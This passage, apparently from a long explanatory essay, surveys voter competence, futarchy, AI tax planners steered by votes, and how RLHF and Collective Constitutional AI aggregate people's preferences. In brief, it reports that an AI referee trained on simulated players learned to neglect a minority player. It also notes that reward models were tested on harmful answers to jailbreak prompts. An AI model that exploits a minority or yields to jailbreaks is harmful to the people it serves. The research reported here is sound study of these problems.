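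Voters may find it easier to notice a cheque than a flood that didn't happen. Healy and Malhotra found that relief won votes only when it was paid directly to individuals, not when it was collective, such as clearing debris. The researchers found little sign that short-sightedness explained the pattern, since the effects were similar whether they counted spending over three years or only in the year before the election. Voters also didn't reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so uncertainty about which president deserved the credit is probably not the main explanation either.

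The pattern also doesn't prove that people oppose spending on preparedness. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study which concluded that legislators underestimate public interest in preparedness. People may well say in a survey that they want flood defences but not think about them when choosing a president. If so, their votes still give politicians the wrong incentive.

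### Sharks, droughts and blame

Christopher Achen and Bartels argue that voters punish governments even for events no government could control. Their best-known example is a series of shark attacks in New Jersey in July 1916, which killed four people and emptied the beach resorts. President Woodrow Wilson stood for re-election that November. Salon (2022) reports their estimate that the attacks reduced his vote share by more than 3 percentage points in the affected counties. Bartels writes that Wilson lost as much as 10 per cent of his expected vote in towns where attacks occurred.

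*Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (Fowler and Hall, 2016) uses data on every fatal shark attack in US history and county election results from 1872 to 2012. It finds no systematic evidence that attacks affect presidential elections. The effect reported for New Jersey became smaller and less certain when Fowler and Hall analyzed the data in other reasonable ways. The result for towns in one county shrank after they corrected errors, and it did not hold in the other beach counties.

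Good Authority's *Do shark attacks influence elections?* describes a search for the same "effect" in elections without shark attacks. It reports that estimates as large as Achen and Bartels's would appear about 32 per cent of the time if attacks made no difference, compared with the 1 per cent implied by the original analysis. Counties near one another often swing together for local reasons, so a handful of beach counties provides much less evidence than the same number of unrelated counties.

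Achen and Bartels replied that they had never claimed that shark attacks generally influence presidential elections, only that they did in an unusual summer when the attacks damaged a local economy. That is a fair answer to the survey of other attacks, but not to the finding that similar swings are common without sharks. *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026) continues the argument over the same election. For now, the New Jersey case is weak evidence about voters either way.

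Bartels also reports that, throughout the twentieth century, presidents' parties lost substantial numbers of votes in states with droughts or very wet weather. Healy and Malhotra's estimates of the effect of disaster damage are also negative, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Even a real effect wouldn't necessarily show that voters are irrational. *Learning about Voter Rationality* argues that a disaster gives voters a chance to learn about the people in office. Suppose half of all mayors are good in a crisis, but voters can't tell which until there is one. Voters might re-elect nearly every mayor in quiet years but remove the half who cope badly after a flood. Floods would then greatly reduce mayors' chances of re-election, even though nobody blamed mayors for the flood itself. To show that voters are irrational, researchers need evidence that they also punish mayors who coped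 well.

The evidence that voters are short-sighted is harder to explain this way. According to Bartels, voters respond strongly to economic growth in the election year and mostly ignore growth in the rest of the term. He estimates that this decided three presidential elections, in 1952, 1968 and 2000. In laboratory experiments, Gregory Huber, Seth Hill and Gabriel Lenz found that people gave too much weight to recent performance even when they were paid to judge the whole record and had the information in front of them.

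### Cues and citizen forecasts

Voters can make a good choice without knowing much if they know whom to follow. *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* lists party labels, statements by opinion leaders and people's own finances among the cues that might replace detailed knowledge. For example, someone who has never read a transport bill can judge it by which party supports it.

In three experiments on national samples, Bullock (2007) found that party cues influenced even very well-informed people. But the cues often had less effect than expected, and much less than changes in information about the policy itself. People therefore use relevant facts when they receive them, although most voters encounter few during a campaign.

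Richard Lau and David Redlawsk took people's party loyalties, policy views and opinions of the candidates as given, and found that about 70 per cent voted, on average, for the candidate who matched these best. Whether the candidate who best matches the majority wins depends on how the mistakes are divided between the two sides. Suppose candidate A is the best match for 52 per cent of voters. If 70 per cent of people on each side vote for their best match, A wins with 50.8 per cent. But if 67 per cent of A's natural supporters and 73 per cent of B's do so, A loses with 47.8 per cent, although about 70 per cent of all voters still vote for their best match.

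Nicholas Miller used US election surveys to study a similar question. For each issue, he compared a simulated referendum with a simulated election in which people chose the candidate whose position they thought was closest to their own. The two results were usually close. This is some evidence that mistakes about candidates cancel out, at least when people vote on one issue at a time. The test takes people's policy views as given, so it can't show whether those views rest on false beliefs.

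Voters also forecast elections well. In *Accuracy of Vote Expectation Surveys in Forecasting Elections* (2014), Andreas Graefe examined 217 surveys from 1932 to 2012 that asked Americans who would win the presidential election. The majority named the right winner in 193 of them, or 89 per cent. Over the last hundred days of the seven campaigns from 1988 to 2012, vote-share forecasts based on these answers had about half the error of ordinary polls published on the same day.

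An ordinary poll asks people which candidate they prefer, while the expectation question asks who they think will win, so they can use what they know about their friends, colleagues and neighbours. If a candidate has 52 per cent support, a poll of 101 people will show that candidate ahead about 66 per cent of the time. If each of the 101 instead names the candidate favoured by most of 11 acquaintances who are a random sample of voters, the majority will be right about 86 per cent of the time.

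People's real acquaintances tend to share their views, and everybody sees the same news. In 2016 most Americans expected Hillary Clinton to win, but she lost the Electoral College despite winning more votes than Donald Trump. The overall record is still impressive, though it shows only that the public is good at predicting how people will vote, not that it can predict what the winner's policies will do.

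### Should knowledge earn extra votes?

Hélène Landemore's *Democratic Reason* (2013) defends democracy partly on the grounds that it makes good decisions. She argues that including everyone brings more ways of thinking about a problem into discussion, and relies partly on the Hong–Page theorem. Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann's *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy* (2018) relies mainly on Condorcet's theorem and examines what happens when voters take cues or follow leaders.

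Both arguments fail if voters' errors lean too far in the same direction. The political theorist Sean Ingham has raised another difficulty. If an election had a 99 per cent chance of finding the right answer, the losers should treat the result as overwhelming evidence that they were wrong. Losing voters seldom change their minds this way, and it would be strange to tell them that they should.

Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) draws the opposite conclusion from the evidence about voters. He compares an ignorant electorate to a jury that ignores the evidence, and argues that people have a right not to be subject to incompetent decisions. Under what he calls "epistocracy", political power would depend partly on knowledge. For example, a government might give extra votes to people who pass a test.

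The closest mathematical support comes from Nitzan and Paroush, who showed that more competent voters should have more weight. But their formula assumes that voters' errors are independent and requires knowing each voter's competence on the question being decided, and a quiz about political institutions measures neither. Ahlstrom-Vij notes that political knowledge is more common among people who are white, male, older and better educated. In the rail example, restricting the vote to people who passed the quiz would give homeowners three quarters of the votes.

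Brennan's answer is that everyone could vote, take the quiz and report their characteristics, and the government could then calculate what the same population would have chosen with full marks. In the rail example, this would restore the renters to half the electorate. But the government would then be choosing laws with a method that Bartels and Althaus used for research, and the method's errors would affect which laws were chosen. The city would build a line because the method predicted 55 per cent support, when only 47 per cent would support it if they knew the facts.

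David Estlund anticipated this kind of problem in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He accepts that accuracy matters, since if fairness were all that mattered, we might as well toss a coin. But he argues that educated people may share biases that do more harm than their education does good. Correcting for race, sex and income may not remove these biases, because they may be linked to a characteristic that nobody has thought to measure.

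Some evidence suggests his worry is realistic. In a 1988 survey, most strong Democrats said inflation had risen under Ronald Reagan, although it had fallen from 13.5 to 4.1 per cent. In 1996 most Republicans said the budget deficit had grown under Bill Clinton, although it had fallen from $255 billion to $22 billion. Bartels writes that such mistakes are often most common among people who are otherwise well informed. Ahlstrom-Vij discusses research by Taber and Lodge in which politically knowledgeable people were more likely to reason towards conclusions they already favoured. He thinks this stubbornness may also protect them from misinformation.

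Some of these wrong answers may be insincere. John Bullock and colleagues offered survey participants money for correct answers and concluded that the usual partisan gaps overstate how differently Democrats and Republicans see the facts. Caplan, in a blog post also called *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, replied that elections resemble the surveys without payment. A single vote almost never changes the result, so voters have little to lose by indulging a belief they would give up for money. If he is right, people could show they know a fact on a test with a reward for passing and still not use it when they vote.

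A test that affects voting power also gives politicians a reason to interfere with it. A bad question in a research quiz produces a poor estimate, but if votes depended on the answers, a governing party could gain seats by choosing questions its own supporters were more likely to get right. Even an honest test would not measure how much each person has at stake, which quadratic voting tries to account for.

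## Letting votes set the objective of an automated policy-maker

Tests of political knowledge are meant to improve elections by changing who votes or how much each vote counts. In another approach, votes stay equal, but citizens vote only on what they want, and someone else works out which policies would achieve it. Some researchers propose giving that job to an automated policy-maker, an AI system that sets rules such as tax rates.

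### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a similar division of labour, with betting markets in place of AI. In *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, Hanson (2013) argues that democracies often fail to combine what people know, while speculative markets do this very well. In his scheme, futarchy, elected representatives oversee the measurement of national welfare, and speculators bet on which policies will raise it.

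*Futarchy*, Hanson's introduction to the idea, explains how a government could use bets to judge a policy that nobody has tried. Suppose a contract pays £1 for every point on an index of national welfare in five years. Bets in one market are called off unless the government adopts a bus tax, and bets in a second market are called off if it does. If the contract trades at £62 in the first market and £60 in the second, traders expect the tax to raise the index by two points, so the government adopts it.

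On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Hanson said that democracy combines both people's values and their information, but combines the information badly. He would keep voting on values and replace only the way democracy combines information.

The division would have helped in the earlier vote on the bus tax, which failed two to one because Carla wrongly believed it wouldn't raise enough money. If the three had voted only on whether the buses would be worth a tax that raised enough money, Ann and Carla would have voted yes and Ben no. Traders would have estimated the revenue, and Carla's mistake would have mattered only if they shared it.

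Beliefs are harder to keep out of a vote on what national welfare means. Suppose voters decide how much weight the index should give to economic output. Gita votes for a high weight because she values material comfort, and Hugh does so because he thinks growth will pay for better hospitals. If Hugh is wrong, the government will pursue something he doesn't want, and no market will correct him, because traders are betting on the index and not on his reasons for choosing that weight. False beliefs that many voters share would enter the index in the same way.

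We could ask Hugh about health instead of output. His vote would then depend on one fewer belief, but he may also be mistaken about which measure of health reflects what he cares about. Votes on more basic aims depend less on beliefs about how to achieve them, but those aims are harder to measure. Statisticians can count pounds and hospital beds more easily than they can tell whether people's lives are going well.

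Voters could also use the definition of welfare to choose policies directly. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* defines national welfare mainly by outcomes, but allows "outcomes" to include actions that people consider good or bad in themselves. A majority that disliked the bus tax could therefore define welfare so that adopting the tax counted as a large loss, whatever traders thought of its effects. Hanson would let courts reject some changes to the definition. A court would have to decide whether voters object to the tax in itself or only expect it to work badly.

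Ballots can therefore only partly separate voters' values from their beliefs. This is still useful when the factual question, such as how much money a tax will raise, is clearly distinct from their values.

### Social Environment Design

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, apply the idea of voting on values to AI. They call their framework Social Environment Design. It works in rounds:

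1. **Vote:** the participants, who may be people or AI systems, report their preferences about the goal. A voting rule turns the reports into a *social welfare function*, a formula that scores an outcome for the whole group from the well-being of its members.
2. **Rules:** an AI system called the principal sets the rules of the economy, such as tax rates, to make that score as high as it can.
3. **Response:** the participants live under the rules for a while, each pursuing their own interests.
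4. **Repeat:** the participants vote again, and the next round starts from wherever the last one left the economy.

When the principal sets a policy, it has to anticipate how people will respond. A tax that would do well if everyone kept working as before may do badly once they adjust. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and the others respond.

Zhang and colleagues give three examples of formulas that participants might choose. If u₁ is the first person's well-being under the rules, u₂ the second person's, and so on up to n people, the formulas are:

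- **Utilitarian:** u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ
- **Nash:** (u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ)^(1/n)
- **Egalitarian:** the smallest of u₁, u₂, …, uₙ

In this example, the principal can choose among three tax systems for Asha, Bill and Cleo, who can disagree about which is best.

| Tax system | Asha | Bill | Cleo | Utilitarian score | Nash score | Egalitarian score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low tax | 1 | 8 | 12 | **21** | 4.6 | 1 |
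| Medium tax | 4 | 6 | 8 | 18 | **5.8** | 4 |
| High tax | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5.0 | **5** |

The Nash formula rewards a high total but penalises inequality, since one very low number drags down the whole product. It also partly avoids having to compare one person's well-being with another's. If we tripled all of Asha's numbers because she uses a different scale, every Nash score would rise by the same proportion and the medium tax would still win. Under the other two formulas, the winner would change to the medium tax. The Nash formula still requires everyone to agree on what counts as zero.

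Zhang and colleagues suggest that voting on objectives, with a rule other than simple majority, might prevent a majority from exploiting a minority. The choice of voting rule matters more than the move to voting on objectives. Bill and Cleo both do best under the low tax. If they can foresee what each formula would lead to, and the majority chooses the formula, they will choose the utilitarian one for the same reason they would have voted for the low tax directly, and Asha will end up with 1. A vote on formulas protects Asha better if people have to choose before they know how they will fare under each.

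The framework can also limit how far the principal changes the rules in one round, which would give a losing minority some protection against sudden changes. But the voting rule can include the principal's own preferences or ignore the participants entirely, as when an auctioneer wants as much revenue as possible. The principal maximises only the current round's objective, so it might use up resources that people will need after the next vote. Zhang and colleagues leave the trade-off between present and later objectives to future work.

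The paper also leaves open whether the principal could make honest voting worthwhile, even approximately. It reports no experimental results because its purpose is to propose a research agenda. The framework precisely describes how votes could direct an AI policy-maker, but it doesn't provide evidence that the result would be good.

### The apple-picking game

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the framework with a computer game in which seven simulated players pick apples. New apples grow only near existing ones, so an area that the players strip completely never recovers. Each player gains by picking quickly, but if they all do, the apples soon run out.

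The principal taxes the players' harvests at three rates, one for the first ten apples, another for the next ten and a third for the rest. It then shares the revenue equally. Each player has a "selfishness" value between 0 and 1. A player at 1 cares only about their own apples after tax, and a player with a lower value also cares about the apples of players nearby.

The principal's objective is:

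score = η × total harvest + (1 − η) × smallest individual harvest

The weight η is the mean of the players' selfishness. When η is 0.40, the principal would give up 1.5 apples from the total to add one to the smallest harvest, because 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. When η is 0.55, it would give up only about 0.8.

The framework relies on participants to report their preferences, and they may not be honest. Suppose three voters prefer a value of 0.3, four prefer 0.4 and three prefer 0.5. If all ten are honest, the mean is 0.40. If the three who prefer 0.5 report 1.0 instead, the mean rises to 0.55, which is 0.05 from the value they want instead of 0.10.

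This could change which taxes the principal chooses:

| Taxes | Total harvest | Smallest harvest | Score if η is 0.40 | Score if η is 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 5 | 83.0 | **112.3** |
| High | 188 | 15 | **84.2** | 110.2 |

Seven of the ten voters prefer the high taxes according to their true weights. But the three who exaggerate get the low taxes, and the worst-off picker gathers 5 apples instead of 15.

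The median of the reports stays at 0.4, so exaggerating helps a voter only under the mean, as it did in the village committee. If the other voters retaliated, with the first three reporting 0 and the middle four reporting 0.25, the mean would return to 0.4, but every report would be false.

Selfishness is also a poor measure of how much someone wants a large total harvest, a problem that using the median wouldn't solve. A completely selfish player who picks slowly would gain from high taxes on the fast pickers, because the revenue is shared equally. A generous player might prefer low taxes, believing they lead to bigger harvests for everyone. The principal could therefore pursue the wrong objective even if every player reported their selfishness honestly.

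### An experiment with human voters

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind trained an AI system to divide money in a way that players would vote for, and tested it with people.

Four people played an investment game for ten rounds. In each round one of them, the "head" player, received 10 coins. In some groups the other three also received 10 coins each, and in the rest they each received the same smaller number, such as 2 or 4. Players secretly chose how many of their coins to put into a common pot and kept the rest. The pot grew by 60 per cent, and a "referee" divided it according to a fixed rule. After playing under two referees, players voted for the one they wanted for a final set of rounds.

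The AI's rule competed against three rules based on familiar ideas of fairness. The middle columns of the table show what players would receive under each of those three rules if the head player put in 5 of her 10 coins and the others each put in all 4 of theirs, making a pot of 27.2 coins.

| Rival rule | How it divides the pot | Head player gets | Each other player gets | Vote for the AI's rule |
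|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 6.8 | 6.8 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | By number of coins put in | 8.0 | 6.4 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | By the fraction of their coins each person put in | 3.9 | 7.8 | 54.5% |

Each rival rule has a weakness. Under the strict egalitarian rule, a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin she contributes, so players gain by keeping their coins and relying on others' contributions, and contributions fell over the rounds. The libertarian rule encourages people to contribute but preserves the initial inequality. The liberal egalitarian rule favours those who started with less, but in the example the head player puts in 5 coins and gets back 3.9, so she has little reason to contribute.

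The AI learned its rule by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many actions and gradually favours those that score well. Training it directly on people would have taken too long and cost too much, so Koster and colleagues used data from earlier games to train neural networks that imitated how people contributed. They also modelled how people voted. In their early trials, the best predictor of a player's vote was the player's payout relative to their starting coins, so the simulated players were more likely to vote for the rule that gave them a higher relative payout. The AI's score was the number of votes it could expect from them.

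The resulting rule was close to the liberal egalitarian one, except that it paid almost nothing to players who put in less than about half their coins. It beat all three rivals overall, but its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule depended on how equal the players' starting coins were. The AI's rule won 64.5 per cent of the vote when everyone received 10 coins, but it had no reliable lead under the most unequal conditions, winning 47.4 per cent when the head player received 10 coins and the others 4 or 2 each.

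Koster and colleagues also trained 61 former players for about an hour to act as referees, and paid them a bonus for every vote they won. New players preferred the AI's rule to the referees by 62.4 to 37.6 per cent. The referees tended to give too little to poorer players who had contributed generously.

The players had just tried both rules with real money at stake when they voted, so they needed no theory about how the rules would work. Voters choosing a tax system usually can't live under two versions for ten rounds each before they decide. The votes also don't record how much each person gained or lost, so a rule that slightly pleased three players and ruined the fourth could win 75 per cent of the vote.

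### When an AI favours the majority too much

Koster and colleagues trained another version of the AI on simulated "rational" players, which tried to maximise their own earnings instead of imitating people. This version came close to such a rule. When players started with unequal amounts, it learned to neglect the head player and pay mainly the other three, who had three of the four votes.

This rule lost the vote to the version trained on imitations of people, which got 57.2 per cent. The human head players quickly stopped contributing when they got little back, which left everyone worse off, including the majority the rule was meant to please. If the head player has 10 coins and the other three have 2 each, and all four put in everything, the pot is worth 25.6 coins. Without the head player's contribution, it is worth 9.6, or 3.2 for each of the others. A rule that paid her 12 to keep her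 contributing would leave each of the others about 4.5.

The simulated players may have misled the AI because they adjusted their behaviour differently from people. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, the preprint of the study, explains that a rational player changed its contribution each round in whichever direction would have raised its immediate earnings. But a person who feels cheated can stop contributing at once. When everyone started with the same amount, the two versions of the AI did about equally well.

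An AI policy-maker can therefore fail the voters who set its objective if it wrongly predicts how people will respond to its rules. A vote on values cannot correct such errors, because prediction is a factual task, which Hanson would give to speculators.

The head player escaped exploitation because the others needed her coins. A poor minority would not have that leverage. If three players had 10 coins each and the fourth had 2, a rule that drove the fourth player away would only shrink the pot from 51.2 coins to 48. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority over a minority, and suggest adding protections for minorities to the AI's objective, much as laws often protect them. They think the danger is smaller in their game because its majority was poor. They say they don't support an "AI government" that makes policy without people, and present the method as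 a way to develop proposals for elected representatives.

### Later systems: fixed goals and elected planners

In several more recent systems, nobody votes on the objective. The simulated government in *ADAGE* (2025) sets taxes to maximise households' lifetime welfare. By getting households to work less, it achieved much higher lifetime welfare than an economy without government intervention. People who wanted more output might have chosen a different objective, but the framework gave them no way to do so. *TaxAgent* (2025) evaluates a tax planner based on a language model by how well it balances equality and productivity.

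In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a planner that infers people's hidden traits, such as their skills and preferences, from what they do and uses those traits to predict how people will respond to its rules. What it learns about people's preferences affects how it pursues its objective, which remains the sum of everyone's returns.

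*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines a fixed objective with elections. A language model plays both the workers, whose incomes and backgrounds are based on US census data, and the planner who sets their taxes. The researchers chose the welfare formula, and the simulated workers had no vote on it. The formula divides each worker's well-being by their income before tax, so the same gain in well-being counts five times as much for someone earning $20,000 as for someone earning $100,000. Some people would consider this weighting fair and others extreme.

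In one version of the simulation, the workers vote every year on whether to keep the planner or replace it with a challenger. The candidates publish their tax plans before each vote. In a run with three workers, two of them repeatedly elected each other, and the third ended up about 25 per cent worse off than the other two. A welfare formula that covered all three workers didn't protect the third once the other two could decide who set the taxes.

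In a run with 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year. Welfare rose sharply when a new planner found an unusually good tax schedule and drifted when a poor one was in place. Karten and colleagues think trying different planners like this can do better than a fixed tax schedule when workers want different things. Both runs used the same small language model for every voter, so they show what such a system can produce but not how often human voters would behave this way.

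Letting people choose the planner is also different from letting them choose its goal. A worker who votes out a planner might object to the goal, to a mistake in pursuing it, or just to her own tax bill. As with the bus tax, her ballot doesn't record the reason.

### Choices that come before the vote

Letting voters set the objective may appear to spare an AI system's designers from imposing their own values. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that it can't do so completely, because someone has to make three choices before the first vote:

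- **Standing:** whose views count?
- **Measurement:** how does the system find out what those views are?
- **Aggregation:** how does it combine them?

In the apple-picking game, only the current players have a say, which excludes people who will want apples from the same trees in future. The system measures each player's views by that player's selfishness and takes the mean.

The choice of who has standing can have large effects. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and most elections exclude them. Future generations can't vote at all. Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers, who gain from a quick journey while the pollution affects everyone else. A tax planner that follows only present voters' preferences could similarly favour spending whose costs fall on people not yet born.

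People's answers depend on how we ask. Someone who cares about the environment may still drive fast. A self-driving car that learns from her driving will go fast, but one that asks how she thinks she should drive will save energy. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how much less people value future gains than present ones. The estimated discount rates ranged from −6 per cent a year to infinity. Preventing £100 of flood damage fifty years from now would be worth about £2,200 today at the lowest rate and nothing at the highest. A planner could therefore build flood defences or ignore them depending on which study its designers used.

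Combining votes can fail even if everybody votes honestly. Suppose one voter ranks the three welfare formulas utilitarian, Nash, egalitarian, from best to worst. A second prefers Nash, then egalitarian, then utilitarian, and a third prefers egalitarian, then utilitarian, then Nash. By two votes to one, the group prefers utilitarian to Nash, Nash to egalitarian, and egalitarian to utilitarian. Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. The apple-picking game can avoid it by having each voter choose a single weight between 0 and 1. If voters' preferences are single-peaked, the median weight beats any other in a majority vote.

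Equal weighting can also protect people from a noisy minority. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it on Twitter, and a small group of persistent users, who in effect voted many times, taught it to be obscene. Baum suggests that giving each person one vote might have produced a better result.

Designers can't avoid these choices by telling the AI to work out the answers, because any method it used would already include some of them. Baum compares this to women's suffrage, since in the United States and elsewhere women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. People have to use the existing voting rules to change those rules. An elected legislature, rather than the engineers, could make the first choices about who counts and how, and the engineers could then build the system accordingly. The legislature's decision would still depend on who was allowed to elect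 it, but at least the public could remove its members.

Baum also examines the argument that an AI's values will be better if they come from a crowd instead of one person. Calling those values "better" requires a standard, and taking that standard from the crowd would make the argument circular. Residents of a town that wants as few road deaths as possible can pool their judgments about which speed limit would achieve this, but how many minutes of travel time are worth one extra death is a matter of preference.

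## When AI models learn or cast the votes

Chatbot developers usually train a chatbot on people's preferences between pairs of answers, and rarely ask people to vote on a goal. The training method combines these preferences, so it acts as an aggregation rule even if nobody chose it as one. In other projects, language models predict how people would vote, or vote on questions themselves.

### From comparisons to scores

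The most common training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fit a *reward model*, which scores every answer, and then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

To get scores from comparisons, they have to assume how the two are related. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, someone who sees answers a and b chooses a with probability:

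e^(score of a) ÷ (e^(score of a) + e^(score of b))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores 1 point higher than another wins about 73 per cent of the time. Developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, so an answer that beat another in 73 out of 100 comparisons would score about 1 point higher.

This makes sense if everyone has the same tastes and sometimes chooses carelessly. But the data would look the same if 73 people firmly preferred one answer and 27 the other. The reward model doesn't account for who made each choice, so it fits a single set of tastes to people who disagree.

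In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that the scores in that case rank answers by their *Borda count*, if every pair is equally likely to come up and there is enough data. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. The name comes from a voting rule in which voters rank the options, and each option gets one point for every option ranked below it.

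The scores follow the Borda count because the best-fitting scores must match each answer's overall win rate. If the scores implied that an answer wins 60 per cent of its comparisons when it actually won 70 per cent, raising its score would improve the fit. The answers that win most often overall therefore get the highest scores.

### A mild majority in the training data

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government aid for students from low-income families. The poorer users need this information to see how they could afford college.

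Suppose there are 80 richer students and 20 poorer ones, and the chatbot has room for one topic.

| Topic | Value to each richer student | Value to each poorer student | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay advice | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Campus life | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Grants | 1 | 30 | 6.8 | 0.2 |

Grants have the highest average value but get the lowest score. They would get the same score if they were worth 300 to each poorer student, because these comparisons record which option people prefer but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options by average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. RLHF does rank them correctly if people's differences act like random noise that affects every answer in the same way. The researchers also warn that giving more weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous.

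The Borda count can also overrule a majority. Suppose 51 people rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and 49 rank them B, A, C. With two points for each first place and one for each second, A wins by 151 points to 149. If the 49 pretend that they like A least, A falls to 102 points and B wins, although 51 people still prefer A to B. People who compare answers for an AI developer could misreport their preferences in the same way. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a remedy proposed by Kleine Buening and colleagues, the "Median-of-MLEs", which uses a median, as in the village committee, and is approximately strategy-proof, meaning that people can gain little by misreporting.

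Another approach is to estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a data set in which people had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They then used pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards).

| Reward model | How often it scored the harmful answer higher | Accuracy in judging helpfulness |
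|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, using the bottom of each answer's range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging each answer by the bottom of its range gives any group that objects to it something like a veto. This is useful when the objection is that the answer is dangerous. It wouldn't help the poorer students. Most users find the information about grants dull, so the bottom of its range would still be low.

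### How much well-being can comparisons lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far a method falls short by its *distortion*, the best achievable average well-being divided by the average that the method delivers. A distortion of 1 means that the method achieves the best possible average, and a distortion of 3 means that it achieves a third of that.

In their model, each user gets between 0 and 1 unit of well-being from each answer. Users choose between answers as the Bradley–Terry model describes, each according to their own well-being. A number β sets how reliably they pick the answer that is better for them. If β is 5, a user who would get 1 unit from one answer and 0 from the other picks the better one 99 per cent of the time, while a user for whom the difference is only 0.1 picks it 62 per cent of the time.

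These mistakes are useful because people who hardly care choose almost at random, so their votes partly cancel out. If people never made mistakes, as in the grants example, the distortion of the Borda count could be infinite.

Some loss is unavoidable even so. Suppose 20 per cent of users get 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer, while the remaining 80 per cent get nothing from A and 0.1 from each of the others. A is then worth 0.2 on average and every other answer is worth 0.08. But if β is 5, A wins only half its comparisons. The minority has ten times as much at stake, but its choices are only about four times as far from 50 per cent, so the larger group cancels them out. If there are many answers, all the comparisons look like coin tosses and no method can tell which answer is A. Any method will therefore probably choose another answer, even though A is worth 2.5 times as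 much to users on average.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) ÷ (1 − e^(−β))

This is about 1.1 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5 and 5 when β is 10. The table gives their results for large β, with unlimited data. The last column covers training that keeps a chatbot close to its original behaviour, as developers usually do.

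| Method | Worst distortion if the chatbot can give any answer | Worst distortion if it has to stay close to its original behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| RLHF | Between about β and β²/4 | Grows at least exponentially with β, and can be unlimited |

Nash learning looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat more than half the time, rather than giving each answer a score. Direct preference optimisation, another common method, skips the separate reward model but has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

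RLHF can do much worse in the last column because its scores depend on which answers people happened to compare. For example, suppose a chatbot gives answers P and Q equally often and almost never gives R. The limit on how much training can change the chatbot keeps R rare, so the choice is effectively between P and Q.

| | Value to 97% of users | Value to 3% of users | Average value | Share of comparisons won against R |
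|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 | 3.2% |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 0.030 | 3.6% |
| R | 1 | 0 | 0.970 | – |

If β is 5, users who compare P and Q directly choose P 71 per cent of the time. But if P and Q are each compared with R 150 times as often as with each other, their scores will depend almost entirely on how they do against R, and Q does slightly better. RLHF will then train the chatbot to give Q, although P is worth more than six times as much to the average user.

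Public rankings of chatbots may have the same problem. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models, and the site ranks the models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to those choices. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top model could therefore be much less useful to the average user than a model ranked below it. The site also shows new and highly ranked models more often. Under some uneven ways of choosing pairs, the distortion has no upper limit.

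These are worst cases among all possible groups of users, and they don't measure how much well-being users lose with any real chatbot. The results also depend on putting everyone's well-being on the same scale, which Dahl found hard to justify. A 2026 survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, lists a reply subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner". A group can also do badly even when the average is good, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines whether the best guarantee can hold for several overlapping groups at once.

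### A constitution from 1,002 people

Developers can also ask people to vote on principles instead of comparing answers. In Constitutional AI, a training method from the AI company Anthropic, a model learns to follow a written list of principles called a constitution. Anthropic normally chooses the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project had members of the public choose them.

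The 1,002 participants were US adults, selected to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers left out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because such people's answers had caused problems in a trial run. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and statements that training couldn't put into effect, which left 275 statements.

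They then used an algorithm to sort participants into groups with similar voting patterns. It found two, one almost twice as large as the other. The score for each statement was:

share of the first group who agree × share of the second group who agree

Suppose 99 per cent of the larger group and 65 per cent of the smaller one agree with a statement. About 87 per cent of all participants agree, but the score is only 0.64. If 86 per cent of the larger group and 85 per cent of the smaller one agree with another statement, it has slightly less support overall but scores 0.73. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would qualify. One vote in the smaller group changes the score more than one vote in the larger group, so the rule doesn't give every vote equal weight.

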